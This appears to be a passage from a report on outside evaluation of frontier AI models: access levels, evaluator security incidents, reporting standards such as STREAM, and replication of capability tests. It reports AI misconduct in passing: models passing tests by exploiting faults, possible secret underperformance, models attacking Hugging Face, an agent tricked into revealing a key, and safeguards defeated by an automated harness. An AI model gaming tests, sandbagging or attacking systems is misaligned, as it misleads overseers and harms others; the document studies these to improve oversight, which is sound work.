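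With access to a model's internal workings, testers can look for knowledge that the model does not show in its answers. They can also alter its calculations directly instead of searching for a prompt that has the same effect. This could provide evidence that a model lacks an ability, which repeated failures to elicit it with prompts cannot prove. This level of access carries the greatest security risk, because testers who see enough of the calculations may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

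With access to training data and internal records, testers can answer questions that tests of the model alone cannot settle, such as whether it solved a problem or had seen the answer in training. But the data and records also contain trade secrets, and transcripts of the company's own tests may include dangerous instructions. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no leading company that had told testers much more about its training data than which subjects the data covered or excluded.

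### Are queries enough?

In January 2024, outsiders tested the leading models almost entirely by querying them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that queries alone were not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts so many inputs that testers must guess which ones matter, and they cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A company that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

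Casper and colleagues used the example of a model that flatters its users to illustrate the difference. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A tester who can only query the model has no evidence that it doesn't, beyond examples in which it didn't. But if no program could tell from the model's internal calculations which side the user was on, the tester would have much better grounds for thinking the model would treat both alike.

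They also pointed out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from work on other models. Researchers had used the internal workings of a published model to compute strings of text that made it misbehave, and the same strings also worked on the closed models. People without deep access to a model can therefore sometimes benefit from deep access to a similar one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the minimum access necessary for an audit, which doesn't rule out seeking deeper access. Queries carry less risk than deeper access and, unlike documents alone, provide evidence about how the actual system behaves.

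The case for giving outsiders full access to a model still rests mostly on what such access might reveal. Researchers have used white-box methods on openly published models to find harmful behaviour and deliberate underperformance, but Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed model. The methods are also imperfect, and nobody has fully explained how a large model works. For now, access to a version without refusals, to the model's written reasoning and to fine-tuning is more clearly useful for testing dangerous capabilities.

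### What evaluators have obtained

Evaluators now have somewhat more access than plain queries. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with details of how the safeguards work and their known weaknesses.

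Outside evaluators have had little time with some unreleased models. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 in 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could already offer grey-box access and 20 days without much risk.

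In 2026 METR also tested the best internal models of four companies, and Anthropic began to give METR employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

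Companies have usually given outsiders access to a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because staff may use a model inside the company long before the public gets it. Tests of the final version could not have caught the models that attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, as it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports the argument. A model tested early may change a good deal before release, so evaluators could repeat the most important tests on the final version.

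### Tools, budget and time

A tester can have deep access to a model and still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point and asks how to make the results useful now that key companies have promised evaluators access. OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, answers much of this question for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps.

An agent's performance depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, records its work and lets it retry when something fails. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep it available to the model. The same model would have looked less capable in a simpler harness.

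Test scores also depend on the computing budget. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in its own hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget anyone had tried. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators to describe such a score as a lower bound. It also wants reports to include the expected cost of each success, because even a low success rate can be alarming if attempts are cheap.

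People who test safeguards need good tools too. When the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a way to get forbidden hacking help on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. They had used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to build a harness that applied the method automatically at each turn. If they had typed prompts by hand, they might have overestimated the safeguards.

Evaluators also need time to examine what the model did. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could do tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its staff then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting faults in them. When those passes were no longer counted as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. So a hurried evaluation can overstate a model's abilities as well as understate them.

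OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex. This saves time, but evaluators who do only what the company advises will miss whatever the company has missed. They need enough budget left over to try their own methods.

### A week with the guarded version

Suppose that a model with good tools and no refusals succeeds in 20% of attempts at a simulated break-in. The company gives evaluators a guarded version for one week. This version refuses in nine attempts out of ten, so it succeeds in only 2%. The evaluators have time for 30 attempts. The chance that all of them fail is

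0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

If that happens, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 10%. This is correct for the model with its safeguards, but the rate without them is about 20%, which is what someone who stole the weights would get.

Evaluators who read the transcripts would find that the model had refused about 27 times. Only three attempts had tested its ability, and three failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%, so the evaluators would have learned almost nothing about what the model can do. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many results refusals have spoiled, which would let readers see this problem.

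Four weeks and 120 attempts on the guarded version would reduce the chance of seeing no success to 9%, while one week on the version without refusals would reduce it to about 0.1%. In this case, removing the refusals helps more than adding time. But if the evaluators had first needed two weeks to build a harness, a single week of access would have been of little use, even without refusals.

### The security objection

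Outsiders have leaked models before. In 2023 Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, use this as an example of accidental exposure. Structured access is meant to avoid handing out copies, as Meta did. A tester who uses the model through an interface has no weights to leak but could still leak passwords and transcripts.

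In August, METR (2026) described two incidents that year in which attackers targeted it. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material had put an AI-written app on a personal server, where a flaw disabled the login without warning. An attacker found the app and got the AI agent running there to reveal its access key. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks, though the key worked only for public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of computing and because an AI company had given it the credits for free, so it received no bill.

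In May, hackers who may have wanted access to the newest models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to search one of its databases, which also mistakenly contained some sensitive model output. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen anything private. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

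These near misses give companies reason to be careful about whom they let in, and they also show the value of dividing up access. The attacker in March got nothing sensitive because METR had not given that researcher any keys to unreleased models. In May the division failed because sensitive output was in a database meant for other material.

METR has six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating a model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions. They learn not to confirm even that METR lacks access to something, because people could then infer what it does have access to. They also learn to be wary of forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

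METR also asks staff not to say, outside official statements, that no company has a model close to doing a particular task. This protects secrets, but some of the people best able to correct a public mistake about AI have to keep quiet.

Casper and colleagues argue that companies can reduce the risk from outsiders to about the level they already accept from employees. Testers can work through an interface or, for the deepest access, in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Testers who leak information can be punished under contracts and professional rules. Employees may even pose a greater risk to trade secrets, because AI companies regularly hire from one another. The comparison with employees is weaker for testers who work remotely, because the company cannot monitor their computers as it does its own.

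### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model without the company's permission, but researchers looking for dangerous abilities have to ask for dangerous things, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could then close their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies.

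The second promise is hard to keep in biology. A researcher testing whether a model will help with a dangerous virus may send the same messages as someone who wants to make one. Anthropic has already blocked scientists because it thought their work could support weapons. If a trusted body approved researchers in advance, the company would not have to guess their intentions, but researchers without connections to such a body might again be left out.

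A safe harbor would protect people whom a company would never invite and could not remove by ending a contract. But it would not give them access to unreleased models. Only a few organisations receive that access, and METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes are repeatedly among them. These organisations mostly study catastrophic risks, and were not chosen by the people whom those risks, or more ordinary harms, would affect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than the public.

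*Model access for third-parties* predicts a growing gap between the models that employees can use and those available to outside researchers. It makes closing this gap a priority, partly because researchers with weaker models get less AI help with their own safety work.

Giving every outside group deep access would not be safe. If each group with deep access had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, ten such groups would have an 18% chance of at least one. But most groups do not need deep access to contribute. A university team that knows a neglected language or a particular kind of fraud could learn a lot by querying an unreleased model with its filters on, and a leak from that team would do much less damage.

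Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access would concentrate power in AI companies, and replied that companies need not decide alone who gets access and how much. Governments or independent civil society bodies could set the rules, and governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers.

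## Reporting standards for capability tests

Most outsiders will never query an unreleased model or spend time at the company that built it, so they have to judge the company's tests from its system card and risk report. Like Robert Boyle's accounts of his air pump experiments, these documents can make readers virtual witnesses, but only if they are detailed enough. Readers need to know the task, which version of the model attempted it, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability, how many attempts it had, how people did on the same task, what went wrong, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

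### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns these questions into a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests. The team came from research institutes and evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, and consulted 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks.

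| Group | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat (3 criteria) | The ability tested and the kind of attacker it would help; the scores that would show the ability to be present or absent; a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the form of the answers and how they score; who wrote the answer key and who checked it. If people graded: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. If a model graded: which model, how it worked and how its grades compared with those of people or another model |
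| Elicitation (3) | The exact versions of the model; the safeguards that were on and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| The model's results (3) | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison (5) | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored, and what time, tools and incentives they had. If not: the reason, and something else to compare the model with |
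| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; the results that would have changed it, and whether the company recorded them in advance; how the model might soon improve; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. For example, a company gets half a point for printing a sample question and answer, and a full point if it also states whether the question is typical. It may black out the name of a pathogen in the sample. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and lose no points as long as that body vouches for it in the report.

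McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criteria with an invented model that scores 47% on a test where experts average 62%, but 64% when it has better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five answers counted for each question. An attacker might not know which of the five answers was best, so neither score shows how useful the model would be to them. Readers need both scores and an account of how the testers got them.

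STREAM applies only to reporting, so a full description of a badly designed test can earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Other bodies have begun to publish advice on running the tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), for instance, explains step by step how to run automated tests, from choosing a test to debugging it.

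### What the reports of 2025 left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests separately and gave reasons, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finishing.

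The best-reported test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any of the reports, they found that 16 of 23 were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met. The companies could therefore have improved their reporting considerably by copying one another. For example, Google gave margins of error for a virology test, while the other two companies gave human experts' scores on it.

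None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion.

Some of the gaps changed what a reader would think of the model. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. One of these comparisons is loose, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer, whereas SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends asking for all the correct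 answers. When SecureBio ran the test that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

Three reports are a small sample. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had written their reports before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues accept that others might score some items differently.

A more basic complaint from critics in 2025 was that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe enough. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it did not explain why o3 fell short of that threshold after matching or beating experts on three of its four biology tests. Google DeepMind did not say what score would have worried it. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than Opus 4, was below its threshold for stronger safeguards. It published thresholds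 for many individual tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones determined its decision.

Some results also suggested that the companies had not tried hard enough to bring out their models' abilities. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, while the previous version had scored 0.51 in an earlier test by METR. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain the difference. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. These results don't prove that the companies' conclusions were wrong, but readers had little way to check them.

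### Before and after safeguards

A model's score also depends on whether its safeguards were on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what the model can do, and tests of the version customers use show how often it refuses dangerous requests.

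A reader who sees only one of these results may draw the wrong conclusion. A company might safely offer a model over the internet if it has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses harmful requests, but the company should not publish the model's weights. A model that does not reliably refuse harmful requests may be safe for now if it has no dangerous abilities, but the company has to fix its safeguards before building a stronger one.

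Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported both. OpenAI did for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not report how often it refused. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place, although customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model. Meta published a single vague sentence about chemical and biological weapons for Llama 3.1.

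Bowen and colleagues also ran a small demonstration. Since they could not get versions of the models without safeguards, they measured ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then made 39 requests that were more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the chemistry questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. The researchers offer these figures as an illustration, not as a safety assessment.

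One objection to running both tests is that a company needs only one good argument, since it hardly matters whether a model refuses if it cannot help anyone make a weapon. Bowen and colleagues reply that the company will need working safeguards for its next model and should find out now whether it has them. That is a good reason for the company to run both tests, but the more pressing reason for an outsider is that refusals can make a capable model look incapable.

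OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, well short of the 80% that OpenAI uses as an expert benchmark. But Astra refused or only partly answered 16 of the questions. When OpenAI counted all 16 as correct to get an upper bound, the score rose to 90%. If Astra had got those 16 right at the same rate as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%.

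Training a model to stop refusing can damage its other abilities, so the version without safeguards is not always the stronger one. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.40 and a version that did not refuse scored 0.35. OpenAI reported both scores and used the higher one.

### The system cards of late 2026

OpenAI's Astra card, from September 2026, includes much of what Reed and colleagues had found missing. For each of four tests of laboratory skill, it gives the number of questions, their source, human experts' scores, and the score OpenAI treats as a warning. In the virology test, OpenAI now requires models to find all the correct answers to a question, as SecureBio recommends. Astra scored 56% on the 322 questions, while 36 virologists had averaged 22%.

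OpenAI also explains how it got from the scores to its conclusions, so readers can judge the reasoning for themselves. After allowing for refusals, Astra passed the warning score on three of the four laboratory tests, so OpenAI treats it as having reached the "High" level, at which a model can give novices meaningful help with known threats. Astra did not pass the warning score on any of the four tests of biological design, and OpenAI concluded that it had not reached "Critical".

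Readers have less information for judging the warning scores themselves. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new design tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says that setting them was difficult, and it expects to change them. Readers would need to know whether it fixed the thresholds before or after seeing Astra's results, though this matters more for Astra's successors, because Astra scored far below them. On elicitation in general, OpenAI writes that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", which gives readers little idea of how hard it tried.

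This much detail also lets readers catch problems. In one test that OpenAI is retiring, a model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but the model wasn't told this. Astra scored 0%. Picking one protein at random would score 20% on average, so the zero may reflect how the task was set or scored more than Astra's knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out that there was only one right answer, because a label in the test software included the phrase "single_true".

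Both companies now publish lists of corrections with their cards. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly. In April, Anthropic removed a quotation from its card for Claude Mythos Preview because the quotation came from a different model.

That card was also the first under a revised safety policy, in which Anthropic puts less weight on scores that rule a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. One reason for this is that models now get near-perfect scores on many of the old tests. But relying on overall judgement makes it harder for a company to state in advance what would change its mind, and such statements were among the main omissions in 2025.

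### What medicine learned from reports and registers

Medicine has used standard reports and advance registration for decades, and researchers have measured their effects. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first appeared in 1996. Authors who follow it state how they assigned patients to treatments, which outcomes they set out to measure, and how many patients dropped out at each stage. The AI equivalent of reporting dropouts would be to state how many attempts the testers started, how many the model refused, how many failed for technical reasons, and how many the testers scored.

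Turner, Shamseer and colleagues reviewed the evidence on the CONSORT checklist in 2012 for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. Trials in journals that had endorsed the checklist did better on 25 of the 27 points the reviewers compared, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

A checklist does not stop authors from measuring many outcomes and presenting the best one as the result they were looking for. Registration is meant to prevent this. Before a trial begins, researchers enter it in a public register and name its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

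*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, after registration became a requirement, only two (8%) did. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease, which the researchers could have presented as the main result if the trials had not been registered.

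Ordinary heart treatment also improved around 2000, which left new drugs with less to add, and researchers became stricter about how they ran trials. Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations and found that later trials were no less likely to compare a treatment with a placebo, and that sponsorship by drug companies made no difference to the results. But 55 trials from one funder cannot show how much of the fall was due to registration.

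The incentives in AI are also reversed, since most people who run a drug trial hope to find an effect, while a company that tests for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none. If registration worked in AI, it should therefore produce more alarming results. A strict plan could also do harm by preventing testers from using a better prompt they discovered halfway through. A company would do better to register the minimum testing it will do and how it will interpret the scores, and to leave its testers free to try harder. In one of the examples McCaslin and colleagues invented, a company tells the British and American government institutes beforehand which results would raise a model's risk rating.

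Registers also reveal trials whose results never appear. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) used ClinicalTrials.gov to show that sponsors posted results on time for only 41% of the trials they were legally required to report. STREAM covers only the tests a company chooses to describe. A public register of capability tests would let outsiders ask about registered tests that a company hasn't described, although the company could still run tests without registering them.

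Someone also has to compare the reports with the register. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals that had all endorsed CONSORT. Only nine reported their outcomes correctly. Together, the 67 trials left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure.

### Why outsiders ask for numbers and rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that experts whom everybody trusts can rely on their own judgement, and usually prefer to, but that experts turn to numbers and strict rules when suspicious outsiders can challenge them. British actuaries, for example, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that only an expert's judgement, not a fixed formula, could show whether an insurance company was sound. The US Army Corps of Engineers had less freedom, because railways, power companies and rival agencies fought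 its dams and canals. It responded by turning the comparison of costs and benefits into a set of uniform rules.

AI companies that defend overall judgement are making the actuaries' argument, but to critics like those the Corps faced. Their judgement may well be better than any formula available today. Outsiders who don't trust them still have reason to want rules, because they can check whether a company followed a rule without judging whether its staff are wise. Porter also recognised the drawback that experts who have to follow a rule cannot use everything they know.

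Few reporting standards for capability tests exist yet. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them, so a company could not report which test results would exceed them. Companies also promised only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development.

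### Evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra argued in September 2026 that the world needs much more concrete evidence about the risk that humanity loses control of AI systems, and about how well companies are managing that risk, before people focus on verifying companies' claims. She thinks the claims about this risk are too vague to check, and that no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions.

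Cotra thinks companies should publish more evidence about dangerous capabilities themselves, and outside investigators should produce more by forming hypotheses and looking for ways to test them. She wants the investigators to practise "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could reach their own view on the difficult scientific questions.

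Cotra expects public reporting to help companies learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share in private because they are competitors. It would also let scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, help write safety standards. Everyone could see which evaluators are rigorous and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra's example of good reporting is METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Its later assessment of Anthropic fell much further short of the ideal because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

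Her argument is strong for loss of control but applies less to biology tests, where some claims are already precise. For example, an auditor with the records could check within a week whether Astra answered 38 of those 60 questions correctly. Such checks are still necessary when a company publishes its evidence.

### The costs of fuller reports

Companies object that a full report could help attackers and rivals. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) lists sample tasks, the models tested, the methods of analysis and the main findings as suitable for publication. It recommends sharing detailed test methods and full descriptions of the threat only with trusted networks, and keeping specific weaknesses of a model private. The Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published this list in March 2025. The three reports that Reed and colleagues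 found to contain no sample questions all came later, so secrecy does not explain that omission well.

Elicitation is harder to report because publishing the prompts would also help an attacker. STREAM allows an independent body to read the prompts and vouch for them instead.

The Forum adds that the right tier may depend on the result of the test. This makes sense for a single dangerous finding, but if companies publish reassuring results in full and keep alarming ones private, the public record will make models look safer than they are. A company could reduce this bias by deciding before each test how much it will publish, and by announcing that a result exists even when it withholds the details.

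Another worry is that honest companies will draw more criticism because they report more. Reed and colleagues examined three of the most detailed reports they could find and left out companies that had published too little to compare, so their criticisms fell on companies that had published a good deal. OpenAI admitted that Astra could secretly underperform in tests, which gives critics an argument against every low score in the Astra card, while a company that never checked for this has nothing to explain. METR has acknowledged that disclosure could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. The best remedy is to ask every company the same questions and score a missing answer as zero. A company could still choose not to look for risks, but readers would see that it had left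 the question unanswered.

Companies can also meet a reporting standard without disclosing much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions. For example, a company must state the qualifications of the people who wrote the test questions, whereas a vaguer standard would require only a description of how it developed the test. Specific questions make empty answers easier to spot, but somebody still has to read the answers. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that card, Mowshowitz treats the model as more dangerous than its predecessor, although some of the biology reviewers disagreed. A short form with a direct question about disagreements would make that fact easier for a hurried official to find.

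Readers also benefit from a second account that the company did not write. SecureBio has published its own reports on some of the models it tested before release. The Astra card includes a summary of SecureBio's results. SecureBio reported a score of 57.8% on the virology test, while OpenAI reported 55.8%, or 63.1% after adjusting for refusals. Much of the difference probably comes from how refusals were scored. OpenAI gave them no credit in its first figure and counted them as correct in its second, while SecureBio left them out. Readers can work this out only because the card explains how each score treats refusals.

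## Repeating the tests

How much a repeated test supports a company's claim depends on what the second team does differently. SecureBio's score for Astra on the virology test was within about two points of OpenAI's, which makes it less likely that either team made a mistake. But both teams used the same questions, so their agreement can't show that the questions measure what an attacker would need to know.

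### Four kinds of replication

Scientists use the word "replication" for at least four things. The simplest is running the same test again on the same model. This shows how much of the first result was luck, but it doesn't correct faults in the test itself. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to between 21% and 40%.

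Other people can also run the test on the same model with their own tools and prompts. If they get a similar score, the result probably did not depend on one team's skill or on a bug in its software.

A team can instead test the same claim by another method. To check whether a model is good at hacking, for example, testers can give it short puzzles, have it attack a simulated company network, or have it attack old versions of real programs. If it does well at all three, the claim does not depend on the peculiarities of one test.

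Finally, outsiders can test a different model, either a later one from the same company or a similar one from a rival. This shows what AI systems of roughly that level can do.

If the original model is secret, outsiders can test a different model on their own but need the company's help for anything else. If the company has withdrawn the model and not kept a copy, nobody can test it again. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, points out that companies update most major models continuously, so even the team that got a result may be unable to reproduce it with a complete transcript.

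Outsiders can still learn something about the original model by testing a different one. If a rival's public model can carry out an attack, it is easier to believe that a secret model of similar general ability can too. If a later and generally stronger model from the same company fails after a serious effort, its withdrawn predecessor would probably have failed as well. But if the later model succeeds, that does not show the company was wrong to say the earlier one lacked the ability, because the ability may be new.

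### The experimenter's regress

When a second team gets a different result, either the first result was wrong or the second team did the test badly. The sociologist Harry Collins spent much of his career studying how scientists decide between these explanations.

In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. They had published articles to follow, and some had detailed instructions from people whose lasers worked. No laboratory succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had visited, hosted or talked at length with someone who had already built one. The builders knew how to make the laser work but could not say exactly which of their actions mattered. Collins called such skill "tacit knowledge", a term he took from the chemist Michael Polanyi.

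The laser builders could at least tell when they had succeeded, because a working laser produces a beam. Collins's other main case, the search for gravitational waves, had no such sign of success. These waves are faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* explains that Collins contrasted this search with the laser, an example of normal science. Around 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected the waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, and Weber's defenders could say that those detectors were no good.

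A good detector is one that gives the right result. But nobody knew whether a good detector should find waves, and they needed a good detector to find out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Huygens and Boyle had faced the same problem when they argued over the suspended water and the quality of each other's pumps.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case in which the original claim held up. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for a very long time. They reported a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Q is higher the more slowly the vibration dies away. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could not get above about 50 million, and some Western scientists began to doubt the Russians.

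In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. They still did not get a high reading. The Russian left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks without measuring a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another crystal. After 90 hours in the laboratory that week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

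Collins gives several reasons why a written report may not be enough. The author may be hiding a trick or have no room to describe it. The author and the reader may focus on different details, so neither thinks to mention the one that matters. An experimenter may do something important without noticing. All of this can happen when people test AI models. A company may keep its prompts secret, and its staff may have habits that nobody has thought to write down, such as how they respond when a model gets stuck. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that results with the best hacking models may depend heavily on how well people direct them.

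The Glasgow group came to believe the Russian result after only a few days in Moscow, before seeing a single high reading, because the Russians' care and skill impressed them. The result turned out to be correct. Evaluators who work inside an AI company may come to trust its staff in the same way, and they should tell readers how much of their verdict depends on that trust.

### When an outsider gets a different score

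If a company says its model cannot do something and an outsider genuinely gets the model to do it, the company was wrong, and its elicitation was probably too weak. The regress hardly arises here, because a working attack is as easy to recognise as a working laser.

A lower score is harder to interpret, because the company may have exaggerated what its model can do or the outsider may have used worse prompts and tools. Collins noticed that mistakes in the sapphire experiments nearly always made the reading too low, because a vibrating crystal can lose energy in many unnoticed ways but can hardly gain any by accident. Most mistakes in capability tests also lower the score. A tool may be broken, the budget may be too small, or the model may refuse. But a score can also be too high if the model has memorised the answers or exploits faults in the test, as GPT-5.4 did when METR tested it. Once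 someone has read the transcripts and ruled these out, the higher of two honest scores usually deserves more weight.

Small differences in wording can greatly affect a test's results. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models would admit to being AI when asked directly. The question's wording explained 26–37% of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. This was a test of honesty, so the figures may not apply to dangerous abilities, but two teams who think they have run the same test may have asked quite different questions.

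The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists several ways out of the regress, starting with calibration. Before scientists trust a new spectrometer on an unknown substance, they check that it reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen. Allan Franklin, who co-wrote the entry, argues that Weber's critics escaped the regress in a similar way. They sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and confirmed that the detectors responded. Real waves might have had a different shape from the pulses, and Weber preferred another way of analysing the data. The critics also tried his method on their own data and still found no waves.

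Outsiders who get a surprisingly low score can first check their setup by running it on a public model whose score other teams have already established. If they get the expected score, their tools and prompts are probably sound. They and the company can then try each other's setups.

*Where Cognition Lives* (2026), a report on experiments with a small AI system, describes a stricter rule. The researchers reported a negative result only if their instrument could detect an effect of the relevant size that they had planted. They adopted this rule after their instruments missed a real effect twice in two days. Evaluators could similarly train a dangerous-looking but harmless skill into a copy of a model, hide it, and see whether a second team finds it.

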